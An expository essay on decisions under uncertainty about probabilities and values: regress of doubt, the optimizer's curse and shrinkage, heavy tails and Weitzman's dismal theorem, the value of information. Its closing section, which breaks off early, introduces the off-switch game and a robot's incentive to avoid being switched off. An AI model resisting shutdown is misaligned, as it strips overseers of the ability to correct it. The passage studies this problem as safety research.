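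Whether the errors shrink depends on what the levels are about. The instrument that measured B may be faulty, the manufacturer's figures for how often it goes wrong may be out of date, and the laboratory that checked those figures may have been careless. Such a list soon becomes hard to extend. If, as Pearl held, doubt about a probability has to come from some contingency, a level that introduces no new way for things to go wrong should not add another 10%.

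An agent's variance can be finite even if no level ever becomes certain. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2005), in *Probability All The Way Up (Or No Probability At All)*, argue that probability cannot turn into certainty unless the data logically exclude every alternative, and illustrate this with an infinite nesting of confidence levels. The variance is still finite if the squares of the errors add up to a finite total, as they do if the errors halve at each level, or if the error at level n is 0.1/n. If the error at level n is 0.1/√n, the total is infinite, but the agent would need something like 10³⁰ levels to double the variance.

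### Doubt about the rule

An agent can also be unsure what to do about its uncertainty. Suppose the health ministry knows every effect of a policy but divides its credence between two moral theories that disagree about animal suffering. It could maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means rating the strength of the reasons for the policy under each theory and averaging the ratings, weighted by credence. Or it could follow whichever theory it thinks most probable, a rule called My Favourite Theory. If the ministry can't decide between these rules, it seems to need a further rule to choose between them, and it may be unsure of that one too.

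The philosopher Andrew Sepielli calls this the "Guidance Regress Problem" in *Should You Look Before You Leap*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine. He wanted morality to guide action, and a morality that gives no guidance to people who are uncertain doesn't do that. But the same objection applies to every rule for handling uncertainty that somebody might doubt. Part of his answer, as Tarsney reports in *Metanormative Regress*, is that some doubts are on people's minds when they act and others aren't. A guitarist who wouldn't bet her life on what the strings are can still play a chord without hesitating, because she isn't thinking about that doubt. Sepielli grants that this explains how people manage to act, but not why acting isn't reckless. He suggests that a leap of faith about a higher-level rule is at least better than one about morality itself. Tarsney finds this plausible for human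 beings, but doesn't see why an agent with unlimited reasoning ability should be unable to act rationally.

Brian Weatherson avoids the regress by holding that people ought to do what the true moral principles require, whatever they believe, and that there are no further rules for the morally uncertain. He argues that every theory eventually holds people to a standard that some of them sincerely reject, so his theory is no worse for doing so from the start.

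Tarsney's strongest objection comes from a case by Abelard Podgorski. The ministry can choose a safe option, worth 0 on either theory, or launch a policy with two equally likely outcomes. The first theory values the outcomes at 1 and −2, and the second values them at −2 and 1. Both theories give the policy an expected value of −0.5, so whichever is true, Weatherson's view requires the ministry to choose the safe option. But suppose the ministry knows that the first theory is true if and only if the first outcome will occur. Then the policy is certain to be worth 1. Realistic cases in which moral truth and events are linked like this are hard to think of, but a rule that forbids an option the agent knows to be better still needs a good justification.

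A theorem by the economist Philip Trammell, which Tarsney also discusses, offers a more hopeful answer. For example, an agent might face a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. The agent gives half its credence to the rule of expected value, which rates the gamble at 1/2, and half to a cautious rule that averages the expected value with the worst case, which rates it at 1/4. The agent is now unsure whether the rating should be 1/2 or 1/4, so it applies both rules to that uncertainty. Expected value gives 3/8, and the cautious rule gives 5/16. The next round gives 11/32 and 21/64. The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size each round, and both ratings approach 1/3. The agent can therefore value the gamble at 1/3 without settling which rule is right.

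In this example, the regress changes the decision rule because the agent is unsure whether to average at all. When it was unsure about a die or an error bar, it averaged over every level of uncertainty, and the order of averaging made no difference. Now, even though all the probabilities and values are known, it will take a guaranteed 0.4 over the gamble, which an expected-value maximiser would never do. It ends up following neither of the two rules it started with.

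The ratings don't always converge. MacAskill, who thinks agents should treat moral and factual uncertainty alike, gives an example in *Normative Uncertainty* (2014) where the ranking reverses at each level. Option X is worth 4 with probability 5/23 and otherwise nothing. Option Y is worth 1 when X is worth nothing, and nothing when X is worth 4. The agent has a credence of 18/23 in expected value and 5/23 in a rule that averages the square roots of the values. Expected value puts X ahead by 20/23 to 18/23, while the square-root rule puts Y ahead by 18/23 to 10/23, a lead four times as large. If only the relative sizes of the leads matter, the agent can call them 1 and 4. It then has an 18/23 credence that X is better by 1 and a 5/23 credence that Y is better by 4, which is the original problem with the options swapped. The next level swaps them back. Trammell replies that ratings at different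 levels have to stay on one scale, so the agent may not rescale them separately at each level.

Trammell's theorem also requires every rule's rating to fall strictly between the highest and lowest ratings from the level below. A rule that rates options only by their worst case doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose an option is worth 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise, and at every level the agent has 99% credence in expected value and 1% in the worst-case rule. The worst-case rating is always 0, so the expected-value rating is 0.99, then 0.99², then 0.99³. After 917 levels it is below 0.0001, and the agent prefers a guaranteed 0.0001 to the option. Hume's multiplication is the right calculation here, and repeated doubt reduces the rating towards zero. My Favourite Theory also breaks the requirement. Tarsney adds that an ideal reasoner would probably have some credence in infinitely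 many rules, which can also prevent convergence.

Tarsney concludes that at least one rule must apply to agents whether or not they believe it. His candidate is that they should act on their beliefs about the reasons for and against their options, which he provisionally takes to mean maximising expected choiceworthiness. The ministry's doubts about animals count because they are doubts about what there is reason to do. Its doubts about expected choiceworthiness don't, because Tarsney thinks beliefs about what is rational are not themselves beliefs about reasons. Weatherson said any theory would need a stopping point like this, which somebody has to accept without having been convinced of it. But an agent that stops there has a fixed rule again, and its uncertainty about moral theories affects its choice only through an average, as the possible loadings of Kyburg's die did.

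## Can doubt about an error bar change which option is best?

Doubts can change which option an agent chooses even if the agent only averages over them. Option B's error bar matters if the 11 is a raw estimate, although it made no difference when the 11 was a considered expectation.

### The highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose an agent estimates the values of three options that are all worth 0, and picks the one with the highest estimate. Its estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average, and each has an error bar of 1. Any one estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three is usually too high. It averages 0.85, so the agent expects an average of 0.85 from an option worth 0. With thirty such options, the highest estimate would average about 2.

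Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It weakens when the options' true values differ, because the best option then often has the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, the 2006 paper that named the problem. If the true values are one error bar apart, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time, and its choice falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average. If they are three error bars apart, it picks the best option 98% of the time, and the average shortfall is 0.07. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation.

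A related problem in auctions is the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01. In a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totaled only $370 million.

An agent under the curse expects too much from its choice, as *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) points out, but the choice itself need not be bad. If all the agent's estimates are equally reliable and it had no reason to favour any option beforehand, the option with the highest raw estimate is still the best bet.

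Unequal error bars are a bigger problem. A small school's average test score depends more on luck than a large school's, since a few unusually good pupils can raise it a lot. *Decision System Engineering* reports that six of the 50 top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania were among the smallest 3% of schools, four times as many as expected if size made no difference. Small samples are also over-represented at the bottom of such rankings. A parent who chose from the top of the list would favour small schools partly because their scores were unreliable.

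### Correcting for a known error bar

The remedy is to combine each raw estimate with what the agent knew beforehand. Suppose that, before measuring anything, it thinks an option's true value v follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It then gets a raw estimate x, which equals v plus an error, and the error follows a bell curve with mean 0 and error bar s. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each v given x is proportional to

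exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(x − v)²/(2s²))

The first factor favours values near 0 and the second favours values near x. Their product is another bell curve, and its peak is also its mean. At the peak the slope is zero, which gives −v + (x − v)/s² = 0, and therefore

considered expectation = x/(1 + s²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the raw estimate towards the prior mean. An estimate with an error bar of 0.5 keeps 80% of its size, while one with an error bar of 3 keeps only 10%. A raw estimate of 1 with the smaller error bar therefore shrinks to 0.8, and a raw estimate of 4 with the larger one shrinks to 0.4, so the agent should take the option that scored 1. The agent doesn't dislike uncertainty, so the error bars affect its ranking only by changing the means.

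For a prior with mean m and variance τ², the formula becomes

considered expectation = m + (x − m) × τ²/(τ² + s²)

Suppose the 10 and the 11 in the running example are both raw estimates, and options of this kind are usually worth about 6, with a standard deviation of 3. Option A's considered expectation is 6 + 4 × 9/10 = 9.6. Option B's is about 9.5 if its error bar is 2 and about 6.6 if it is 8, so the agent should now choose A either way.

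As *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explains, Smith and Winkler recommend ranking options by these corrected values. The correction also removes the expected disappointment. Each corrected value is the average true value of all the options that would have produced the same estimate, including those that reached it by luck, so choosing the highest one introduces no further bias. This depends on the prior being right. If options like B are usually worth 9 rather than 6, the agent has been too sceptical.

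Companies that run many experiments use corrections of this kind. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for online tests at Meta, which launches the changes that look best in testing. The method gives each experiment its own amount of shrinkage instead of applying one factor to all of them. *SAGE* (2026) applies shrinkage to the choice between prompts for an AI system, after finding that an apparent cumulative gain of 29.4% was too optimistic. The correction was substantial because the measurement noise was larger than the real differences between prompts.

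Removing bias is a different aim from picking the best option. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes three definitions of the winner's curse and warns that debiasing an estimate tends to make it noisier. An agent that only has to choose wants the option with the highest considered expectation, whether or not it can give an unbiased forecast of how well that option will turn out.

### When the error bar is unknown

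Now suppose the agent doesn't know s. It measured each option with a different instrument. Each instrument is equally likely to be good, with an error bar of 0.5, or bad, with an error bar of 3, independently of the other. The prior for each option's value again has mean 0 and variance 1. One option gets a raw estimate of 1 and the other gets 4.

The estimates are themselves evidence about the instruments. A raw estimate is a true value plus an error, so its variance is 1 + s², which is 1.25 for a good instrument and 10 for a bad one. If V is that variance, the probability density of a raw estimate x is

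exp(−x²/(2V))/√(2πV)

For the estimate of 1, this density is 0.239 if the instrument is good and 0.120 if it is bad. The two were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that the instrument is good is now 0.239/(0.239 + 0.120), or about 0.666. The considered expectation is 0.8 if the instrument is good and 0.1 if it is bad, which gives

0.666 × 0.8 + 0.334 × 0.1 ≈ 0.57

For the estimate of 4, the densities are about 0.0006 and 0.0567. A good instrument would hardly ever produce such a high number, since 4 is about 3.6 standard deviations from the mean, while for a bad one it is only about 1.3. The probability that the instrument is good falls to about 0.01, and the considered expectation is

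0.01 × 3.2 + 0.99 × 0.4 ≈ 0.43

The agent should choose the option that scored 1. The high score of 4 is strong evidence that the instrument behind it is bad.

Simpler ways of handling the doubt give the opposite ranking. One is to replace the two possible error bars with a single one that has their average variance, (0.25 + 9)/2 = 4.625, and divide both estimates by 5.625. Another is to average the corrections for good and bad instruments while still treating the two as equally likely.

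| How the agent treats the estimates | Option that scored 1 | Option that scored 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes them at face value | 1 | 4 |
| Uses one error bar with the average variance | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Averages both corrections, 50–50 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| Also updates on how good each instrument is | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The agent in the last row is an ordinary expected-value maximiser. It doesn't penalise uncertain options or need a special rule for second-order probabilities. It would still get 0.57 and 0.43 if it merged the good and bad instruments into one distribution of errors. The calculation in the second row is wrong because it keeps that distribution's variance but leaves out its fat tails.

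A higher raw estimate can therefore mean a lower considered expectation. As the raw estimate rises from 0 to 1.85, the considered expectation rises to about 0.78. It then falls to about 0.43 near a raw estimate of 3.9, because the agent loses faith in the instrument faster than the reading rises. Beyond that point the agent is nearly certain that the instrument is bad, and the considered expectation rises again at a tenth of the rate of the raw estimate. After the dip, an option would have to score about 5.7 to beat the one that scored 1.

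The ranking reverses only if the agent doubts the two instruments separately. If it had used the same instrument for both options, the score of 4 would have cast doubt on the score of 1 as well. The agent would have multiplied both scores by the same factor, about 0.114, giving 0.11 and 0.46, and the option that scored 4 would still have ranked higher. An agent with a general worry that all its estimates may be unreliable therefore has no reason to reorder them if they share a prior and the same doubtful error bar.

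### Rejecting outliers

Bayesian statisticians have studied this kind of behaviour since the 1960s, mainly as a way of dealing with outliers. *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) traces this work to de Finetti, who noticed in 1961 that one extreme observation can distort the conclusions of a model that uses bell curves. Dawid worked out in 1973 when a heavy-tailed distribution would prevent this, and O'Hagan gave conditions in 1979 that are easier to check. In that paper, a distribution has heavy tails if the probability of an extreme value falls only as a power of its size, which is much slower than in a bell curve.

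*Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013) presents a result of Dawid's that gives conditions under which the agent's expectation returns to what it was before the observation. In the two-instrument example, the expectation does not return all the way, because even the bad instrument has bell-curve errors. Suppose instead that the errors follow a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than the bell curve, with 3 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees mean heavier tails). For a very large raw estimate x, the considered expectation is then roughly 4/x. A raw estimate of 40 gives an expectation of about 0.1, and one of 400 gives about 0.01, so as the raw estimate grows, the agent ends up ignoring the measurement completely.

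Bell curves, by contrast, always produce a compromise between the prior and the estimate. If the prior is 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and the estimate is 10 with an error bar of 1, the considered expectation is 5, five standard deviations from each. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, object that this compromise is unrealistic because it conflicts with both pieces of evidence, when usually one of them is wrong.

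An agent shouldn't always attribute a surprising estimate to measurement error, though. Andrade and O’Hagan observe that when two sources roughly agree, their variances determine how much weight each gets, but when they conflict, the source with the heavier tails is discounted. If the prior has heavy tails and the errors do not, the agent should give up the prior and believe the estimate. Someone who invests in start-ups, a few of which return a hundred times the money, has less reason to dismiss a very high estimate than someone who compares savings accounts.

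Independent readings that agree also make an outlier harder to reject. Suppose a second instrument, again equally likely to be good or bad, also gives 4 for the option that scored 4. The most likely explanation, at about 92%, is still that both instruments are bad and agree by chance. But the considered expectation rises from 0.43 to 0.94, so the option is now better than the one that scored 1.

An agent may instead want to estimate how variable something is. Andrade and O'Hagan show that an outlier then always has some influence on the estimate, however extreme the outlier is. O'Hagan and Pericchi caution that the proofs cover fairly simple models, not the complicated ones that statisticians routinely use.

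### When the average does not exist

The unknown error bar in the example could not be larger than 3, but an agent that estimates it from a limited number of past observations may have no such limit. If the quantity follows a bell curve for each possible error bar, and the agent starts from a standard prior over error bars, then averaging over all of them gives a Student-t distribution. This looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has heavier tails. The tails are heavier when the agent has seen less data, because the degrees of freedom increase with the number of observations.

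Those tails can leave an option with no expected utility. Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, found that small changes in the assumed distributions or prior information can determine whether expected utility exists. CRRA (constant relative risk aversion) is an assumption about preferences that economists often use. One such utility function is −1/C, where C is consumption, so halving consumption doubles the loss.

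Suppose the agent is unsure of the logarithm of future consumption, C. The average of −1/C is finite if that logarithm follows a bell curve with a known variance, but minus infinity if it follows a Student-t distribution. With 10 degrees of freedom, the density of a fall of size y in the logarithm eventually shrinks like 1/y¹¹, while the loss grows like eʸ. Doubling the fall from 50 to 100 makes the density about 2,000 times smaller but the loss about 5 × 10²¹ times larger. More data would raise the power above 11, but the average would still be minus infinity because an exponential eventually outgrows any power.

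Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, builds on Geweke's example to prove a general result he calls the "dismal theorem". He shows that people would give up an infinite amount of consumption today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future if they have only a finite amount of data about the error bar and there is no limit on how bad things could get. This holds even if there is a worst possible outcome for each size of error bar, because a larger error bar makes that outcome worse. The result requires a prior that falls off no faster than a power law as the error bar grows.

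Weitzman suggests that, for catastrophes with no clear upper limit, economists may not need a separate principle of ambiguity aversion, because ordinary expected utility already makes an agent far more averse to an unknown error bar than to a known one. But if every option has an expected utility of minus infinity, the agent can't rank them.

The obvious reply is to give utility a lower bound. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines that deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. With a utility function like −1/C, where C is consumption, society should pay even if the probability of impact were 10^−1,000,000, which nobody would accept. If near-zero consumption is extremely but not infinitely bad, expected utility stays finite. A set of disasters with total probability p can then lower it by at most p times the difference between the best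 and worst utilities.

Weitzman himself sets a floor on consumption, based on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Depending on that amount, the floor is about 1% or 0.1% of present consumption. He objects that the results then depend on where the floor is. He had already made this objection in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman 2009), a reply to an earlier critique by Nordhaus, where he argues that economists can easily remove the infinity but not this sensitivity to the floor.

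This problem is more serious when the agent knows less. Suppose the change in log consumption follows a Student-t distribution centred on zero, with a scale of 0.1 and 3 degrees of freedom, and people have the utility function −1/C and don't discount the future. With a floor of 1%, they would give up about 1.25 units today for a guaranteed extra unit later. With a floor of 0.1%, they would give up about 5.5. With 10 degrees of freedom, they would give up about 1.03 with either floor. I think Weitzman is right that a floor doesn't solve the problem when data are very scarce, but even a moderate amount of data can make the choice of floor unimportant. He accepts that, for any fixed floor, enough data restores the ordinary result.

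Nordhaus also doubts that the tails are heavy enough in practice. He uses ice-core records to argue that the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is very unlikely to exceed about 12 °C, which would rule out the infinite case. He also looks at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe falls were common, and their sizes roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 4.2, but about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. With an exponent of 3, the infinite case would arise only if relative risk aversion were at least 4, compared with 2 for the utility function −1/C.

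This evidence concerns heavy tails in consumption itself, while Weitzman's are in the logarithm of consumption, which allows far more extreme falls. Nordhaus therefore disputes whether the Student-t is the right model for log consumption, not the mathematics that follows from it. Weitzman answers that past data provide little information about events outside past experience. The wars and revolutions in Nordhaus's sample happened while other countries could still send aid and buy exports.

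Nordhaus's most useful objection to the dismal theorem, for an agent comparing options, is that it contains no policies. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, the possibility of such an asteroid would lower the expected utility of every policy and give no reason to prefer any of them. He adds that if a policy's effects are separate from the uncertain damage, the uncertainty cancels out when the agent compares the policy with doing nothing. A heavy tail can change which option is best only if some options do more than others to make the disasters in it less likely or less harmful.

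## Why does the spread matter when choices repeat or more can be learned?

The agents in the last section chose once, using the evidence they already had. If an agent chooses repeatedly, or can learn more before choosing, the spread of a second-order distribution can change its decision even when every considered expectation stays the same.

### Repeating a bet with unknown odds

Suppose an agent makes n bets and wins each with the same unknown probability p. Its second-order distribution for p has mean m and variance Var(p). For any particular p, the variance of the number of wins is n × p × (1 − p). Averaged over the possible values of p, this comes to n × [m(1 − m) − Var(p)]. The agent also doesn't know whether to expect many wins or few, which adds n² × Var(p). The total is

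variance of the number of wins = n × m(1 − m) + n(n − 1) × Var(p)

With a single bet the last term is zero, so the spread has no effect. With 100 bets and a mean of 0.5, the standard deviation of the number of wins is 5 if the agent knows that p is 0.5. If the agent thinks every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, Var(p) is 1/12 and the standard deviation is about 29. Every total from 0 to 100 wins is then equally likely, so the chance of 30 wins or fewer is about 31%, compared with about 1 in 25,000 when the agent knows that p is 0.5.

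Making more bets doesn't average out uncertainty about the odds they share. An insurer that is sure each policy has a 1% chance of a claim should expect 100 claims from 10,000 policies, give or take 10. From a million policies it should expect 10,000, give or take 100, so the uncertainty falls from 10% of the expected total to 1%. But suppose the chance is equally likely to be 0.5% for every policy or 1.5% for every policy. The standard deviation is then about 51 claims for 10,000 policies and about 5,000 for a million. It stays at about half the expected total however many more policies the insurer sells.

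As with Myers's program, this matters only if the agent's utility isn't linear in its total. An insurer that has sold 10,000 policies and would go bankrupt after 130 claims has about a 0.2% chance of bankruptcy if it knows the claim rate and about 47% if it doesn't. A sales team that gets a bonus only for at least 70 successes in 100 calls should prefer an unknown success rate to a known rate of 50%. It has a 31% chance of the bonus if every success rate is equally likely, but almost none if it knows the rate is 50%.

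People can easily forget that a series of bets depends on one shared unknown. *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an example from Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*. Before the 2008 financial crisis, people in finance thought a fall in a very large number of house prices was much less likely than a fall in only a few, although house prices were correlated.

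### Trying the unknown arm

The insurer must accept whatever the rate turns out to be, but an agent that can change course can benefit from the spread.

Suppose an agent gets two plays on a slot machine with two arms. One arm pays 1 with a known probability of 0.5. The other pays 1 with an unknown probability p, whose mean is also 0.5. The agent's utility is linear in its winnings, so it doesn't care about risk. If it plays the known arm twice, it expects to win 1 in total.

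Suppose instead that it starts with the unknown arm and thinks every value of p is equally likely, a prior that statisticians write as Beta(1,1). A win would raise its mean for p to 2/3, and it should then play that arm again. A loss would lower the mean to 1/3, and it should switch to the known arm. It expects to win

0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1.083

so trying the unknown arm first is worth about 0.083. The advantage nearly disappears if the agent already knows p fairly well. After 49 wins and 49 losses, its distribution would be Beta(50,50), which also has a mean of 0.5. Another win would raise the mean only to 51/101, and the gain would be about 0.0025. With only one round left to play there is no gain in either case, because the agent can't use what it learns.

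The average gain in this example is Var(p), because a win happens with probability m and raises the mean by Var(p)/m. The unknown arm is therefore worth trying because of its variance, even though the same variance could bankrupt the insurer.

The gain is larger with more rounds, because the agent can keep choosing an action that turns out to be good. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), a machine learning paper, describes an extreme case. Every action but one gives a reward at random half the time. The remaining action either always gives a reward or never does, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The agent should try that action first and keep choosing it only if it gives a reward. But an agent that stored only each action's probability of giving a reward on the next round couldn't tell the actions apart, because every probability would start at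 one half. It could find the special action only by luck, so its expected losses would grow in proportion to the number of actions.

### Good's theorem

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes asked whether, when two probabilities are equal, people should prefer to act on the one based on more knowledge, a question he found "highly perplexing". The statistician I. J. Good gave part of an answer in 1967. He proved that an agent that has precise probabilities and maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses, and expects to do better if some possible result would change its choice.

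Others saw this before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, credits Savage with an earlier proof and finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who compared a bettor with more information to one with less over a series of gambles. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had also sketched a version in the 1920s, in a note published long after his death.

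To see why the theorem holds, let P(e) be the probability that the evidence turns out to be e, and let EU(A | e) be the expected utility of act A given that result. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for all possible results:

value of choosing now = max over A of Σₑ P(e) × EU(A | e)

An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result:

value of looking first = Σₑ P(e) × [max over A of EU(A | e)]

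The act that is best now will still be available after the agent looks. So for each result, the best act given that result is at least as good as the act the agent would have chosen without looking, and the second total can't be smaller than the first. It is larger if some result with positive probability would make another act better than the agent's present choice.

In the running example, where the considered expectations are 10 for A and 11 for B, finding out whether B's error bar is 2 or 8 would be worth nothing by itself, because the agent would choose B either way. Finding out B's true value would be worth something, because the agent could switch to A if B turned out to be worth less than 10. If B's value follows a bell curve, the average gain from finding it out is about 0.4 with an error bar of 2 and about 2.7 with an error bar of 8. Suppose that finding out B's value lowers the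 agent's payoff by 1. The agent should then investigate if the error bar is 8 but not if it is 2. Knowing the error bar beforehand is therefore worth about 0.3 because it lets the agent decide whether to investigate, even though it gives no reason to prefer A or B.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms points out that the proof assumes the evidence is free and that getting it does not change the options. Costello violates the second assumption in an Abbott and Costello film when he lights a match to check that it is dry, which uses it up. The proof also assumes the agent is certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best act. Someone who knows they always panic after reading medical test results might do better not to read them. If free evidence never ran out, an agent that always waited for more would never act.

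The agent need not be able to put the evidence into words. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds when an agent expects to change its mind just by thinking, as long as it trusts the process. This trust is a condition on second-order probabilities. Given that my later probability for a claim will be x, my probability for it now should be x. Ulysses didn't trust the sirens in this way. He expected their song to convince him that the rocks were safe, but that was no reason to think they were, so he took precautions against hearing it. Deferring to a better-informed adviser can also count as learning. But the theorem can fail for agents that represent their beliefs by a credal set.

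Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem as usually stated is false. In one of his examples, you would rather read a crime novel than a biography, but a plot summary would spoil the novel. In another, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take without any evidence about them, and has put $1 in that box. Somebody offers you a note that is 90% likely to name the right box. If you ignore the note, you'll take the box the psychologist predicted and get the dollar, whereas if you read it, you'll follow it and get 90 cents on average.

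I find these examples convincing, but they depend on unusual features. Knowing the plot makes the novel less enjoyable, and the psychologist has rewarded the choice you would make in ignorance. Neither problem comes up when an agent tests an instrument or tries an unfamiliar arm.

### The same 10%, before and after

The clinic patient in Pearl's paper, with a 10% chance of gastric cancer, comes from an example by the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A specialist may be unwilling to decide anything before asking many more questions. If the chance is still 10% after the patient answers them, an endoscopy (an examination of the stomach with a camera) may then be reasonable, because further questions are unlikely to change the figure much.

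Suppose that an endoscopy lowers utility by 5 units and that finding a cancer raises it by 100. At a 10% chance of cancer, an immediate endoscopy is worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5. Suppose also that the specialist can ask questions first without losing any utility, and that the answers are equally likely to leave the chance at 1%, 10% or 19%. The specialist would then skip the endoscopy at 1%, and perform it at 10% or 19%, where it is worth 5 or 14. Asking first is worth (0 + 5 + 14)/3, or about 6.3, so the specialist should ask. If the chance is still 10% afterwards and no useful questions are left, the specialist should perform the endoscopy.

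If the patient refuses to answer, as in Pearl's variation, the specialist is no surer of the 10% but should still perform the endoscopy straight away, just like one who has finished asking questions. Whether to wait therefore depends only on the uncertainty the specialist could resolve before having to act, not on how confident they are in the 10%.

### Do these cases need probabilities of probabilities?

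Some people take examples like these to show that ordinary probabilities aren't enough. *Probability, knowledge, and meta-probability* (Chapman 2013) describes a game with three boxes that take $1 coins. For each coin, the brown box returns $2 with probability 0.45 and otherwise nothing. One of the two identical green boxes returns $2 with probability 0.9, and the other never pays. The player draws a box at random from a sack and has 100 coins to use or keep.

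If the box is brown, the player should keep the coins, because each one returns only 90 cents on average. If it is green, the first coin also has a 0.45 chance of paying, but the player should put it in, because one payout proves that the box is the good one and the player can then nearly double the remaining money. Chapman leaves the question of when to give up as an exercise. The player should stop if the first two coins both fail, and this plan leaves the player with about $138.60 on average.

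Chapman concludes that a single probability doesn't capture everything the player knows, and proposes adding a "meta-probability", a second-order distribution that he adapts from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Kyburg made a similar complaint in 1968, when he compared someone who offers two-to-one odds on the first ball from an urn of unknown composition with someone who offers the same odds after 1,000 draws, about half of them black. He thought the second person was out of their mind in a way the first was not, although the obvious probability is one half in both cases.

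Jeremy Salwen replied to Chapman that ordinary expected utility is enough if the player compares whole plans and not single coins. He reduced the game to two coins, which leaves four possible plans. The average amounts that a player ends up with are as follows:

| Plan | Green box | Brown box |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both coins | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Insert both coins | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| Insert one, and the other only if the first pays | $2.26 | $1.86 |
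| Insert one, and the other only if the first fails | $1.44 | $1.85 |

The boxes differ only for plans that respond to the first coin, because two payouts in a row have a probability of 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405 with a green box but only 0.45² = 0.2025 with the brown one. A joint distribution over the two coins already includes this difference, and Kyburg later defended replacing higher-order probabilities with joint distributions of this kind. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) makes the more general point that accurate separate predictions of each outcome are not enough for good sequential decisions, but accurate joint predictions allow nearly optimal play in problems like the two-armed one.

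Salwen also gave an example to show that a second layer doesn't fix a bad calculation. A shop's managers keep track of how many days an employee has worked since the last payday, but forget when that payday was, so every working day has a one in five chance of being payday. The employee earns $100 a day. Each morning the employee multiplies $100 by one fifth, decides that $20 isn't worth getting up for, and stays at home. A distribution concentrated around one fifth wouldn't help, because the employee's mistake was to leave out the pay that today's work would add to a later payday.

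Chapman answered that he had never denied that decision theory could solve the game. He meant that two situations can have the same probability of a payout yet call for different actions, and he conceded that "simple" might have been a better word than "single". In a follow-up, *Probability and radical uncertainty*, he describes the game as one in which "simple probability was not sufficient".

Both sides agree on the arithmetic, and I think Salwen is right that the game needs no new theory. But other commenters gave a practical reason to keep the second layer. A player with 100 coins and a box of unknown quality faces about 10³⁰ possible sequences of payouts, too many to list. If the order of the results makes no difference, a distribution over the box's payout rate contains the same information. The player can update it after each coin and forget everything else, including the box's colour.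 A Beta distribution requires tracking only two numbers.

### What people do with a single draw

People respond to the spread even when they have only one draw and can't learn anything first. Dewitt, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Second Order Uncertainty and Prospect Theory*, asked 946 people to imagine they had won £1,000 on a game show and had to draw one ball from one of two bags. Each bag held 100,000 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. They saw the results of 100 draws from one bag and only three to nine from the other. A red ball would win £500 for some participants and lose £500 for the rest.

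When the two samples had the same proportion of red balls, 56% of people chose the well-sampled bag if red won money, and 75% did if red lost money. Among those who could win, the choice also depended on how common red balls seemed. Fewer than 20% chose the well-sampled bag when one in seven draws from the thinly sampled bag had been red, compared with just over half when six in seven had been. Among those who could lose, a majority always chose the well-sampled bag, even when its sample suggested a risk of losing 15 percentage points higher than the other bag's.

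Dewitt and colleagues interpret the results for gains as a taste for uncertainty when the chance of winning is low and a dislike of it when the chance is high. But an ordinary expected-utility maximiser might show the same pattern. If every proportion of red balls was equally likely beforehand, drawing one red in seven gives an expected proportion of 2/9, or 22%, while 14 in 100 gives only 15%. Six in seven gives 78%, while 86 in 100 gives 85%. The smaller sample should move the agent's estimate less from its starting point of one half, so the bag with the smaller sample is the better bet when red looks rare and the worse one when red looks common.

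This explanation doesn't work for losses. The same agent would avoid the thinly sampled bag when red looked rare and choose it when red looked common, but most participants avoided it in both cases. They seem to have disliked the uncertainty itself, although no money was at stake in these imaginary choices.

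## When should an agent unsure of its values let someone else decide?

An agent that is unsure how good an option is can sometimes ask a person who knows. If the agent is a machine built to serve that person, the answer may be an order to switch off. AI safety researchers have asked whether a machine's uncertainty about its own objective would give it a reason to obey such an order.

### The off-switch game

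A robot with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, because it can't fetch the coffee once somebody has turned it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this problem with one robot and one person. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. It wants to maximise the person's utility, but it doesn't know what U is. It can do one of three things:

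- It can act at once, without giving the person a chance to intervene. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

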